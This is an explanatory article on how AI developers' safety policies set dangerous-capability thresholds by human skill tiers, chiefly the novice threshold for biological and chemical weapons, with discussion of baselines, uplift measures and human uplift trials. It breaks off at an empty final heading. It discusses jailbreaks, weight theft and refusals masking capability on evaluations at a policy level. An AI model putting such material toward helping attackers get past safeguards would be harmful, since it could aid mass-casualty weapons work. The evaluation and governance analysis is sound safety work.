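# Novice, expert and expert-team tiers in thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

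## Why thresholds refer to human skill

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model's developer, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. The companies that build the most advanced models include these thresholds in published safety policies. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. The thresholds cover a few ways a model might contribute to very large harm, mainly chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

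Many thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities describe the capability by reference to people. A model reaches such a threshold when it can, for example, help a beginner make a known weapon, stand in for a rare specialist, or do the work of a research team. A threshold's anchor is whatever the model is measured against, and a skill tier is an anchor that consists of people with a certain level of competence. The anchor could instead be a task, a rate of progress, or an amount of damage, so the choice of people needs some explaining.

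### The if-then logic

A threshold is part of a conditional promise. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form of that promise. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if it needs time to build them. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

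His main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious amateur a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. That ability triggers two kinds of safeguard. The developer must reliably stop determined users from getting the advice, so there can be no easy jailbreaks (patterns of dialogue that get a model to drop its refusals). It must also make terrorists very unlikely to obtain the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because anyone who has the weights can undo the refusals. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even store the model.

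Thresholds let people who disagree about when, or whether, a model will gain a dangerous ability agree to the same commitment. Safeguards are required only once a model has the ability, so someone who expects it next year can expect safeguards then, and someone who thinks it will never arrive can expect to pay for little more than testing. Developers can also avoid putting strong safeguards on models that lack the ability, which matters because those safeguards cost money and can interfere with legitimate use.

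Companies differ in when reaching a threshold has consequences. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

Both halves of the if-then conditional have caused problems. The "if" depends on being able to tell when a model has the ability. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model fell sufficiently far below it. A year later, announcing the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that preset levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not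 say with confidence whether they had passed it. The "then" has also become less binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version dates from July, still includes a table of thresholds but separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company declines to commit to those recommendations unilaterally.

### Novices, experts and expert teams

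The lowest tier is the novice. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats, and OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The novice in these policies therefore has more technical knowledge than the average person. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no deep expertise in the field.

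A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in the same field by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat that the expert could not have developed alone.

The highest tier is the expert team or state programme. In 2025, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could substantially raise the weapons development capabilities of moderately resourced state programmes "with relevant expert teams". Karnofsky's companion piece, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), cites an old precedent for measuring at this level. In the Nth Country Experiment, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in the United States asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon with basic support and no classified information. The laboratory wanted to know how far a country without experienced weapons designers could get.

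The kind of harm changes with the tier. OpenAI ties its novice threshold to more frequent attacks with known agents, and its expert threshold to the spread of new agents that could kill millions. The tier also affects how strong the safeguards have to be, because the people the model would help are also the ones who will try to gain access to it. A filter that stops a lone amateur may not stop a state, so Karnofsky wants stronger protection at the state-programme tier, enough to resist concerted attempts to jailbreak the model or steal its weights.

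### Why people serve as the measure

In their early policies, companies explained little about how they had chosen the thresholds. Karnofsky notes this but doesn't fault them, because working everything out first could have taken years. His own reasoning provides part of the missing explanation.

One reason thresholds refer to human skill is that the natural starting point for a threat model is a person or group able to do the harm today. A threat model describes who would cause the harm, by what steps, and where the AI model would help. Karnofsky mostly restricts himself to abilities that at least some humans have, to avoid speculating about AI that can affect the world in arbitrary ways. He asks what risks would arise if a model had the cognitive abilities of a certain type of human expert and anyone could copy it, run it at scale and hand it to many users. The question is still hypothetical,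 but answers can draw on a body of knowledge about what experts can do, and no such knowledge exists for an arbitrary superhuman system.

Experts can also grade a model's answers or stand in for the model. In an experiment that Karnofsky describes, volunteers work on harmless laboratory tasks with advice from a specialist over chat, while a control group works without one. The transcripts show which steps are hardest and where advice makes a difference, and evaluators can turn the volunteers' questions into quick tests for a model. The experiment would also test the threat model, because if a human expert cannot get amateurs through the work by chat, a model that is only as good as the expert probably cannot either.

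Thresholds that refer to human skill are also easier for non-specialists to understand. A legislator who can't interpret a benchmark score can understand the claim that a model could help an undergraduate make a weapon. But a threshold that is easy to understand may still be very hard to test. Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds as occasions to persuade other companies and governments to act. It says this mostly did not happen, partly because it was uncertain whether models had crossed them.

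For weapons, though, the argument depends mostly on the claim that a lack of skill is what stops attackers now. Karnofsky holds that someone with the right experience could make certain chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget, without materials that are especially hard to get, though he notes that experts dispute this for biological weapons. If he is right, skill is what most would-be attackers lack. Anthropic makes a similar assumption about new weapons, calling scarce human expertise "currently the primary barrier". The history of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is at least consistent with this. The sect put great effort and money into chemical and biological weapons, but Karnofsky judges that its more challenging projects ultimately failed. On this view, a model that supplied the missing skill would remove the one obstacle that now keeps most ill-intentioned people from making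 such weapons.

### The pool of attackers

A short sum shows why the size of a tier matters so much:

expected capable attackers = people with the skill × share with the intent

Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a mass-casualty attack if able to, and that a model increases the number of people with the skill from 30,000 to 3,000,000. The one-in-a-million rate and the 3,000,000 figure are invented. The expected number of capable attackers rises from 0.03 to 3. If each person's intent is independent of everyone else's, the chance that at least one capable attacker exists rises from about 3 percent to about 95 percent, even though people are no more malicious than before.

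Published estimates give the smaller pool some basis. Karnofsky quotes congressional testimony estimating that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus, and adds that others might think the number lower. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) started from more than two million doctorates in the life sciences and related fields over thirty years. He assumed that one in twenty of these people had the relevant laboratory training, and that one in twenty of those were practised enough to succeed with most known viruses. That leaves over 5,000 people, or 0.005 expected attackers at the invented rate of intent. The two estimates differ by a factor of six, but that difference would be small compared with the effect of a model that opened the skill to millions.

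The hundredfold increase holds whatever the rate of intent, as long as the rate is the same in both pools, but the absolute numbers depend on that rate. At one in a billion, the larger pool yields 0.003 expected attackers, and the case for costly safeguards looks much weaker. Nobody knows the true rate, and it may well differ between the two groups, since specialists have spent years in institutions that might notice something wrong with them.

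The calculation leaves out several factors that would lower the result. It treats skill as something that a person has or lacks, but a novice with a good adviser has only some chance of success. Karnofsky offers 10 percent as an illustrative minimum for a "substantial" chance, and at that rate the 3 expected attackers become 0.3 expected successes. Karnofsky also concedes that tight enough controls on key supplies could make some weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. Part of laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and cannot easily put it into words, so a model that provides everything an expert could write down may still leave its user without enough skill. The police may also find the attacker first, and they are more likely to catch an amateur who needs months of purchases and failed attempts. Some of these factors probably lower the result more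 for novices than for experts, so the true increase is likely to be less than a hundredfold.

### Helping, replacing and outperforming

Phrases such as "expert-level" conflate three questions about a model: whom it helps, whom it replaces and whom it outperforms. The answers can differ for the same model, and each question needs its own kind of evidence.

OpenAI's novice threshold concerns the help a model gives novices. The direct way to test this is to give the model to one group, withhold it from a similar group, and compare what they achieve. The difference is called uplift, which means how much more a person or group can achieve with the model than without it.

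Some of Anthropic's thresholds concern whether a model can replace skilled people. One covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the rare specialists whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. A model can meet another, for automated research, by substituting for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. For both thresholds, the evidence has to show that the work can be done without these people.

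A test of whether AI outperforms humans compares their scores. OpenAI, for example, lists a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as one sign of Critical capability in AI self-improvement. This standard compares the agent with the best that people can do and does not involve a user.

A model might outperform specialists, help novices or replace specialists without doing all three. It might beat specialists on written questions but be useless to a student whose samples keep dying for reasons he cannot describe. It might help a novice without replacing anyone, as a good textbook does. It might also replace a specialist without being better than him. Karnofsky remarks that a secret weapons project could find AI easier and less risky to work with than top-tier human recruits, so a model would only need to be good enough for the work.

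A single threshold can contain more than one of these questions. Karnofsky's own proposal for the novice tier is a model that advises an amateur as effectively as a human expert would, such that the amateur has a substantial chance of success. Suppose the model's advice is somewhat worse than an expert's, but the amateur succeeds anyway because he can ask it four hundred questions a day. The model has then met the half of the proposal that concerns help and failed the half that concerns replacement. Anyone applying the threshold would have to decide which half was the point. (The help, presumably, since that is where the harm comes from.)

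### Relative anchors, absolute anchors and uneven profiles

A relative anchor defines the threshold as uplift over a baseline, meaning the tools and help a person is assumed to have without the model. OpenAI measures help to novices against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The fixed dates matter because if the baseline moved forward every year to include the latest AI, each new model might improve too little on the last one to cross the threshold, however much help had built up over the years.

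An absolute anchor defines a threshold by what the model can do, regardless of who uses it or what else is available. OpenAI's Critical level for biology includes one, which a model meets if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the whole production of a biological threat "without human intervention". An evaluator can test for this without a control group or a view about what people could do in 2021. However, a model can cross an absolute threshold without adding to the danger if the same ability is already freely available elsewhere. An absolute anchor can still mention people, as in a threshold for a model that can do all the work of a company's researchers.

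Skill tiers work as a measure because people who can do the hard parts of a job can usually do the easy parts, so the word "expert" sums up a whole set of abilities. A model, however, may exceed experts at some parts of a job and fall below novices at others, an uneven profile that many people call jagged. Karnofsky encountered this problem with cyberattacks, where a model without broad competence might still find software vulnerabilities far faster than any human. Comparing the model with an existing expert would not test for this, so he proposed stating the threshold as a rate of discovery and testing it by giving vulnerability researchers the model and measuring how much faster they work. He allows that, similarly, models might speed up AI research by acquiring abilities that complement those of human researchers without copying them.

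## The novice threshold for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a threshold for models that could help people with modest training make biological or chemical weapons that already exist. Anthropic calls its threshold CB-1 in the reports it publishes alongside its models, and OpenAI's is the High level for biology and chemistry. The two thresholds cover similar people and weapons, but their wording differs enough that a model could cross one and not the other.

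OpenAI's text dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of September, it was still "working on a framework" for the structured safety arguments it wants before training runs continue, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes new reviews and safeguards but announces no replacement, so the April 2025 wording still appears to be in force.

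### What the companies wrote

| | Anthropic, CB-1 | OpenAI, High |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" |
| How much help | The model can "significantly help" them | The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to succeed |
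| What they do with it | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Create a threat |
| Which weapons | Chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Known biological or chemical threats |
| Compared with | Not stated | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |

Both companies set their thresholds for people with some scientific training rather than for laypeople. This makes the thresholds easier for a model to reach, because a science graduate needs less help than someone who has never worked in a laboratory. A model could therefore cross both thresholds without being able to help most of the public make these weapons.

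OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a relevant background, while Anthropic requires only a technical one. A civil engineer is therefore a novice by Anthropic's definition but probably not by OpenAI's. A model that can guide a biology graduate, but not a civil engineer, through making a weapon has crossed OpenAI's threshold. Whether it has also crossed Anthropic's is unclear, because Anthropic doesn't specify whether the model must help some people with basic technical backgrounds or most of them.

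Anthropic's threshold also requires help through deployment, whereas OpenAI's requires help only with creation. If the thresholds are read literally, a model that could help someone produce a biological or chemical agent but not release it would cross only OpenAI's. OpenAI's threshold is harder to meet in another respect, because a novice must be able to create the threat with the model's help. Anthropic's requires only significant help, which a model could give to someone who would probably still fail.

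Neither company quantifies "significantly" or "meaningful". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for meeting Californian and European law, gives some idea of what the company looks for. It reuses the High wording for the middle of three tiers. The lowest tier is surprisingly broad and includes step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and unprompted troubleshooting of common failures. In the examples for the middle tier, the advice resembles direct contact with a specialist, would be hard for a non-specialist to find on the open internet or in manuals, and leads to successful troubleshooting. The difference seems to be between giving correct instructions and helping someone recover when the instructions fail. Evaluators still have to decide how much like a specialist the model must be.

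OpenAI also uses the same wording for its High threshold with two different definitions of severe harm. The Preparedness Framework defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The companion document includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that killed 200 people would count as severe only under the companion document's definition.

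### Help compared with what

Counterfactual assistance means uplift, so whether a model meets the threshold depends on the baseline. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, and OpenAI also uses it to decide which risks to track. A risk qualifies only if it is "net new", meaning that the same actor could not cause the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with tools like those available in 2021 and no frontier AI.

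Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. This is close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline, but the difference grows over time because published research and commercial laboratory services have kept improving since 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline can include those improvements, while a comparison with 2021 leaves them out and so attributes their effect to the model.

Anthropic's current policy doesn't state a baseline for CB-1. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic compared its models with non-AI tools such as search engines and textbooks, and it probably still intends that comparison. But the next row in the current table of thresholds, on new weapons, uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, and a reader could reasonably assume that the same baseline applies to CB-1. The choice matters because the best models of 2023 could already explain a good deal of biology.

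A fixed baseline and a moving one diverge as public models improve. In these invented figures, each model helps novices somewhat more than the one before:

| | Novices who succeed | Gain over 2021 tools | Gain over the best earlier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | | |
| Model A | 4% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Model B | 7% | 5 points | 3 points |
| Model C | 10% | 8 points | 3 points |
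| Model D | 13% | 11 points | 3 points |

Suppose evaluators count a gain of five percentage points in novices' success rate as meaningful. Model B and every later model cross this threshold when compared with the tools of 2021. But if evaluators compare each model with the best option available before it, none crosses the threshold, even though novices' success rate has risen from one in fifty to more than one in eight.

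A developer has a good argument for the moving baseline if attackers can already use Model C. Withholding Model D would then lower novice success by only three points, and safeguards on it would inconvenience scientists for little gain. But if Model C's developer blocks questions about weapons and protects the weights, the right comparison is with the best model that anyone can download or easily jailbreak. Every developer can also make the same argument about its own three points, which is how the total reaches eleven.

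Both companies do consider their rivals' models, but at a later stage of the decision. OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If a comparison with those models is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report.

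A 2021 baseline also gets harder to test against every year. A control group in 2026 cannot reproduce the conditions of 2021, because search engines now return AI-written answers and some volunteers will have learned part of their science from a chatbot. Evaluators can bar the control group from using AI, but the resulting baseline is closer to Google DeepMind's than to OpenAI's. OpenAI's example of help that is hard to find on the open internet has no date either, so an evaluator might well compare the model with today's internet.

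### Ratios, points and levels

Even with an agreed baseline, uplift could mean either the percentage-point increase in the success rate or the ratio between the rates with and without the model. Suppose the model raises novices' success rate from 2 percent to 5 percent in one hypothetical trial and from 30 percent to 45 percent in another. The second trial shows the larger increase (15 points, compared with 3), but the first shows the larger ratio (2.5, compared with 1.5).

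| | Ratio | Difference | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-success trial | 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 times | 5 − 2 = 3 points | 5% |
| High-success trial | 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5 times | 45 − 30 = 15 points | 45% |

A relative anchor can use the ratio or the difference, and here the two rank the models in opposite orders. An absolute anchor uses only the level reached. If the threshold were 10 percent, which Karnofsky offered as an illustrative minimum for a substantial chance of success, only the model in the high-success trial would exceed it. But the novices in that trial already exceeded 10 percent before they had a model, so using the level alone would attribute existing danger to the model.

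The relevant number depends on the threat model. When each attack does limited damage, as with repeated use of a known chemical agent, total harm grows with each success, so the difference in percentage points matters. Out of a hundred attempts, the model adds 3 successes in the low-success trial and 15 in the high-success trial.

The order can reverse when a single success would be the catastrophe, as with an agent that spreads from person to person. What counts then is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds:

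chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an actor makes ten independent attempts, raising the chance that each one succeeds from 2 to 5 percent raises the chance of at least one success from about 18 to about 40 percent. Raising it from 30 to 45 percent increases the chance of at least one success only from about 97 to above 99 percent, because a catastrophe was already nearly certain. With a single attempt, the 15-point rise would matter more than the 3-point rise.

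Ratios are also more useful when a trial covers only one step of a longer process. If the remaining steps together succeed 10 percent of the time and the model doesn't affect them, a rise from 30 to 45 percent on the tested step raises overall success from 3 to 4.5 percent. Success increases by a factor of 1.5 in both cases, but the overall increase is only 1.5 percentage points, so applying the trial's 15-point increase to the whole weapon would overstate the added danger tenfold.

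The level of success reached also matters because it may affect how many people try. A would-be attacker might give up or choose a simpler weapon at a 5 percent chance of success, but go ahead at 45 percent. If so, attempts rise with the success rate, and any calculation that holds attempts constant understates the effect.

OpenAI describes the risk at the High level as a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks. That reads more naturally as a ratio than as a number of points, since it takes the present frequency as its starting point. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a figure, so evaluators at either company could disagree about which of the two trials showed a meaningful effect.

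### The first decisions

Anthropic acted on its novice threshold on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which protect against misuse and theft of the model. For every earlier model, the company had clearly ruled out the ability to help novices make weapons. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model had this ability, and it called the step precautionary and provisional. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the ordinary safeguards.

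ASL-3 relies heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. According to Anthropic's current description, it also includes exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls.

The focus on novices affected how strong this security had to be. Eight days before the release, a new version of Anthropic's policy took effect, under which ASL-3 security no longer had to keep out sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this tier comes from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, one technique that defeats a model's refusals in general, is more likely to cause that than theft, and the few employees who might be able to steal a model would not change the risk much. This reasoning is sound if the threat really is a large pool of amateurs, although loosening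 a requirement just before having to meet it invites suspicion. The same reasoning would not apply to a threshold about states, which might recruit such an insider.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards. OpenAI said it was acting out of caution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

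So neither decision is evidence that AI could help novices make weapons in mid-2025. Both companies had stopped being able to show the opposite.

### Why "cannot rule out" became the working test

OpenAI has since said that, more generally, it has treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic's 2025 policy already placed the burden of proof on showing that a model had not reached a threshold.

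Evaluators cannot safely test a model by having novices try to build a weapon with it, so they rely on substitutes such as written exams, questioning by specialists, and trials on harmless laboratory work. A model that fails an exam on the basics of a process is unlikely to guide anyone through it, so a poor score is fairly good evidence of safety. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, since a model that knows the answers may still be no help to a beginner. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has.

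While models were weak, such tests could show that they were not dangerous. Once models scored well, the tests could no longer establish whether they were dangerous, and the companies had to choose between risking needless safeguards and risking the absence of necessary ones. Needless safeguards cost money and frustrate biologists, but missing safeguards could contribute to mass deaths if the threat model is right.

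Low scores have also become less reassuring. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to elicit them. A model may also score badly because it declines to answer.

Refusals can considerably lower a model's score on a test of biological knowledge. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that it offers only to organisations it has approved. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, with no further training, and differs in what it will answer and who may use it. On an exam about biological risk that OpenAI developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent of the questions and GPT-6 Astra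 refused 29.2 percent. With refusals counted as wrong, they scored 78.3 and 63.3 percent. Because the weights are identical, the 15-point gap seems to come from the limits on what each model will answer.

OpenAI treats a score of 80 percent on this exam as an indication of High capability, and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3 percent. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate ability that safety training may be hiding. That score is 85 percent. With this adjustment, Infobae reports, the model passes the High mark on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI kept the High rating. The adjustment applies the "cannot rule out" reasoning to individual questions, because evaluators assume the model knew the answer whenever it declined to give one.

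In practice, companies apply safeguards once their tests can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold, which may happen when the model is still well below it. A company that could convincingly measure how much a model helps novices could wait until the model was close to the threshold, but a company that has only a written exam must act once the model does well on it. Trials with real novices are the obvious way to measure this help, but they are slow and their results have been hard to interpret.

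Acting early hinders researchers, because many questions about dangerous biology are also ordinary questions in medicine. GPT-Rosalind-6 partly addresses this. OpenAI keeps the model's High rating but relaxes refusals for laboratories that can show a legitimate purpose and control who has access, so the threshold affects who may use the capability more than whether anyone may use it.

### Vagueness and judgement

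*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the April 2025 version, praises the framework's structure but objects that OpenAI mostly doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The post also expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, though more about the cyber threshold than the biological one. This concern has some force for the novice threshold, because a company that wanted to release a model without safeguards could call its uplift real but not meaningful, without clearly violating the policy.

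Anthropic conceded much of this in February 2026, when it said that its preset levels had proved ambiguous, but it did not sharpen the wording. Its current text still uses the phrase "significantly help", and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. It recommends instead that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. This shifts the focus from the model's capabilities to the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The recommendation still relies on the word "significantly", and Anthropic accepts that people may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment.

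The defence of an inexact threshold is that a more exact one would only hide the judgement involved. In 2024 Anthropic stopped using tests fixed in advance, saying that they may miss new risks or be far stricter than the danger warrants, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one. The exam in the GPT-Rosalind-6 case supports this defence. Someone at OpenAI had to decide whether a refusal counts as a right answer, and the verdict on the exam depended on that decision, despite the apparent precision of a mark of 80 percent. OpenAI calls the final determination a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests are.

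*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, takes a similar view of the rewrite as a whole. GovAI argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow in practice. But GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

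That last problem seems more serious than the vague wording. Courts and doctors also apply words like "significant", but other people can check their decisions. Anthropic would like third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. For now, it requires external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits important information. Crossing CB-1 alone does not trigger a review. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, senior management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

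## Trials of whether AI helps novices

A controlled trial is the direct way to test whether a model helps novices, but few developers run one. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists such a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had published one with GPT-4 in 2024. Two much larger trials followed in 2026, one in a laboratory and one using written tasks.

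### Anthropic's planning trial

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a planning trial to help decide which safeguards the model needed. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. Average scores were 25 percent for the control group, 42 percent for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 percent for the group with Claude Opus 4.

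Anthropic measured uplift as the ratio of the assisted score to the control score, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out that the model had reached the novice threshold. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 had not reached that threshold.

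With groups this small, the ratio depends heavily on how the control group happens to perform. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been about 2.9, above the lower line. Anthropic gives the control score as 25 percent plus or minus 13, so a three-point difference is well within the uncertainty. No model could have reached the upper line, because five times 25 percent is more than a perfect score.

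All the participants, including those with Opus 4, made critical errors. The trial therefore showed that the model helped people write much better plans, but not that it helped anyone write one that would work.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices with practical work. The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that brings together major AI developers, helped pay for the trial and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

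A novice in this trial was an adult with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Undergraduates made up 81 percent of participants. Half of the participants came from the biological sciences, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and other fields.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the same internet access plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They blocked AI tools on the first group's devices, including AI summaries in search results. The second group's models lacked the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before they were assigned to a group. They then attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic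 sequence, using non-pathogenic substitutes. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A gap this small could easily arise by chance.

This comparison is weak because it rests on nine successes. If two more people with AI had succeeded, their group would have been ahead, at 7.8 percent. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8 percent to succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Given the control group's success rate of 6.6 percent, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12 percent.

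Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get more out of the data, since many more people completed individual tasks than the whole core sequence. The model uses results from the easier tasks to inform its estimates for the harder ones, and it allows for differences in people's skill. It estimates that a novice with AI is about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice without it. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 percent probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval). That range includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the probability of any benefit is about 86 percent.

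The estimate is suggestive, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, which can unintentionally favor an analysis that shows an effect. Their alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which is somewhat reassuring. The figure of 1.42 applies to a single task. For completing all three core tasks, the same model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

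The AI group's advantage was clearer on more detailed measures. Its success rate was higher on four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it. Those with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start and make progress, but it did not visibly help them finish.

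These results are all for models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Developers have released several generations of models since then, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

### From written plans to laboratory work

Claude Opus 4 was available in both trials. In the planning trial, it raised scores by a factor of two and a half. In the laboratory trial, Opus 4 and other models from the same period had an uncertain effect on single tasks and no visible effect on the core sequence. The trials had different participants and tasks, so comparing their results doesn't precisely measure the gap between planning and doing. The gap probably has several causes.

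Rubrics give partial credit for partly correct protocols, which usually fail in the laboratory. In a trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, participants had 16 hours to write a protocol for a demanding virology task. Graders checked it for 18 errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. People with the model avoided about three quarters of these errors, making 4.3 on average, but no participant wrote a complete protocol. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

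Novices also get less from a model than it can provide. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, far more than the laboratory estimate. However, the models alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the people with AI never gave a model a picture of their work. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

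The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, but the evidence for it is mixed. Growing cells is supposed to depend on tacit skill, yet more than half of the control group managed it, many more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory work. Anthropic saw no uplift, partly because everyone did surprisingly well, with or without Claude. Another pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave complete beginners a more complex procedure and compared OpenAI's o1 plus the internet with the internet alone, but it was too small to give a statistically significant result.

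Wrong information from the models was also part of the problem. On one of the hardest tasks in the laboratory trial, which involved assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group but were about equally likely to request the right ones. A better model could fix this even if users were no more skilled, so the gap between plans and laboratory work may have narrowed since 2025. No published trial seems to have tested this. Amazon researchers compiled a list of earlier trials in July 2026, and the most recent of the three laboratory trials on it is the one by Hong and colleagues.

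The laboratory trial also left out some of the problems an attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, so they did not have to set up a laboratory or buy supplies without attracting attention. Planning trials can cover those problems, but participants only write plans and do not carry them out.

### Amazon's threshold criteria

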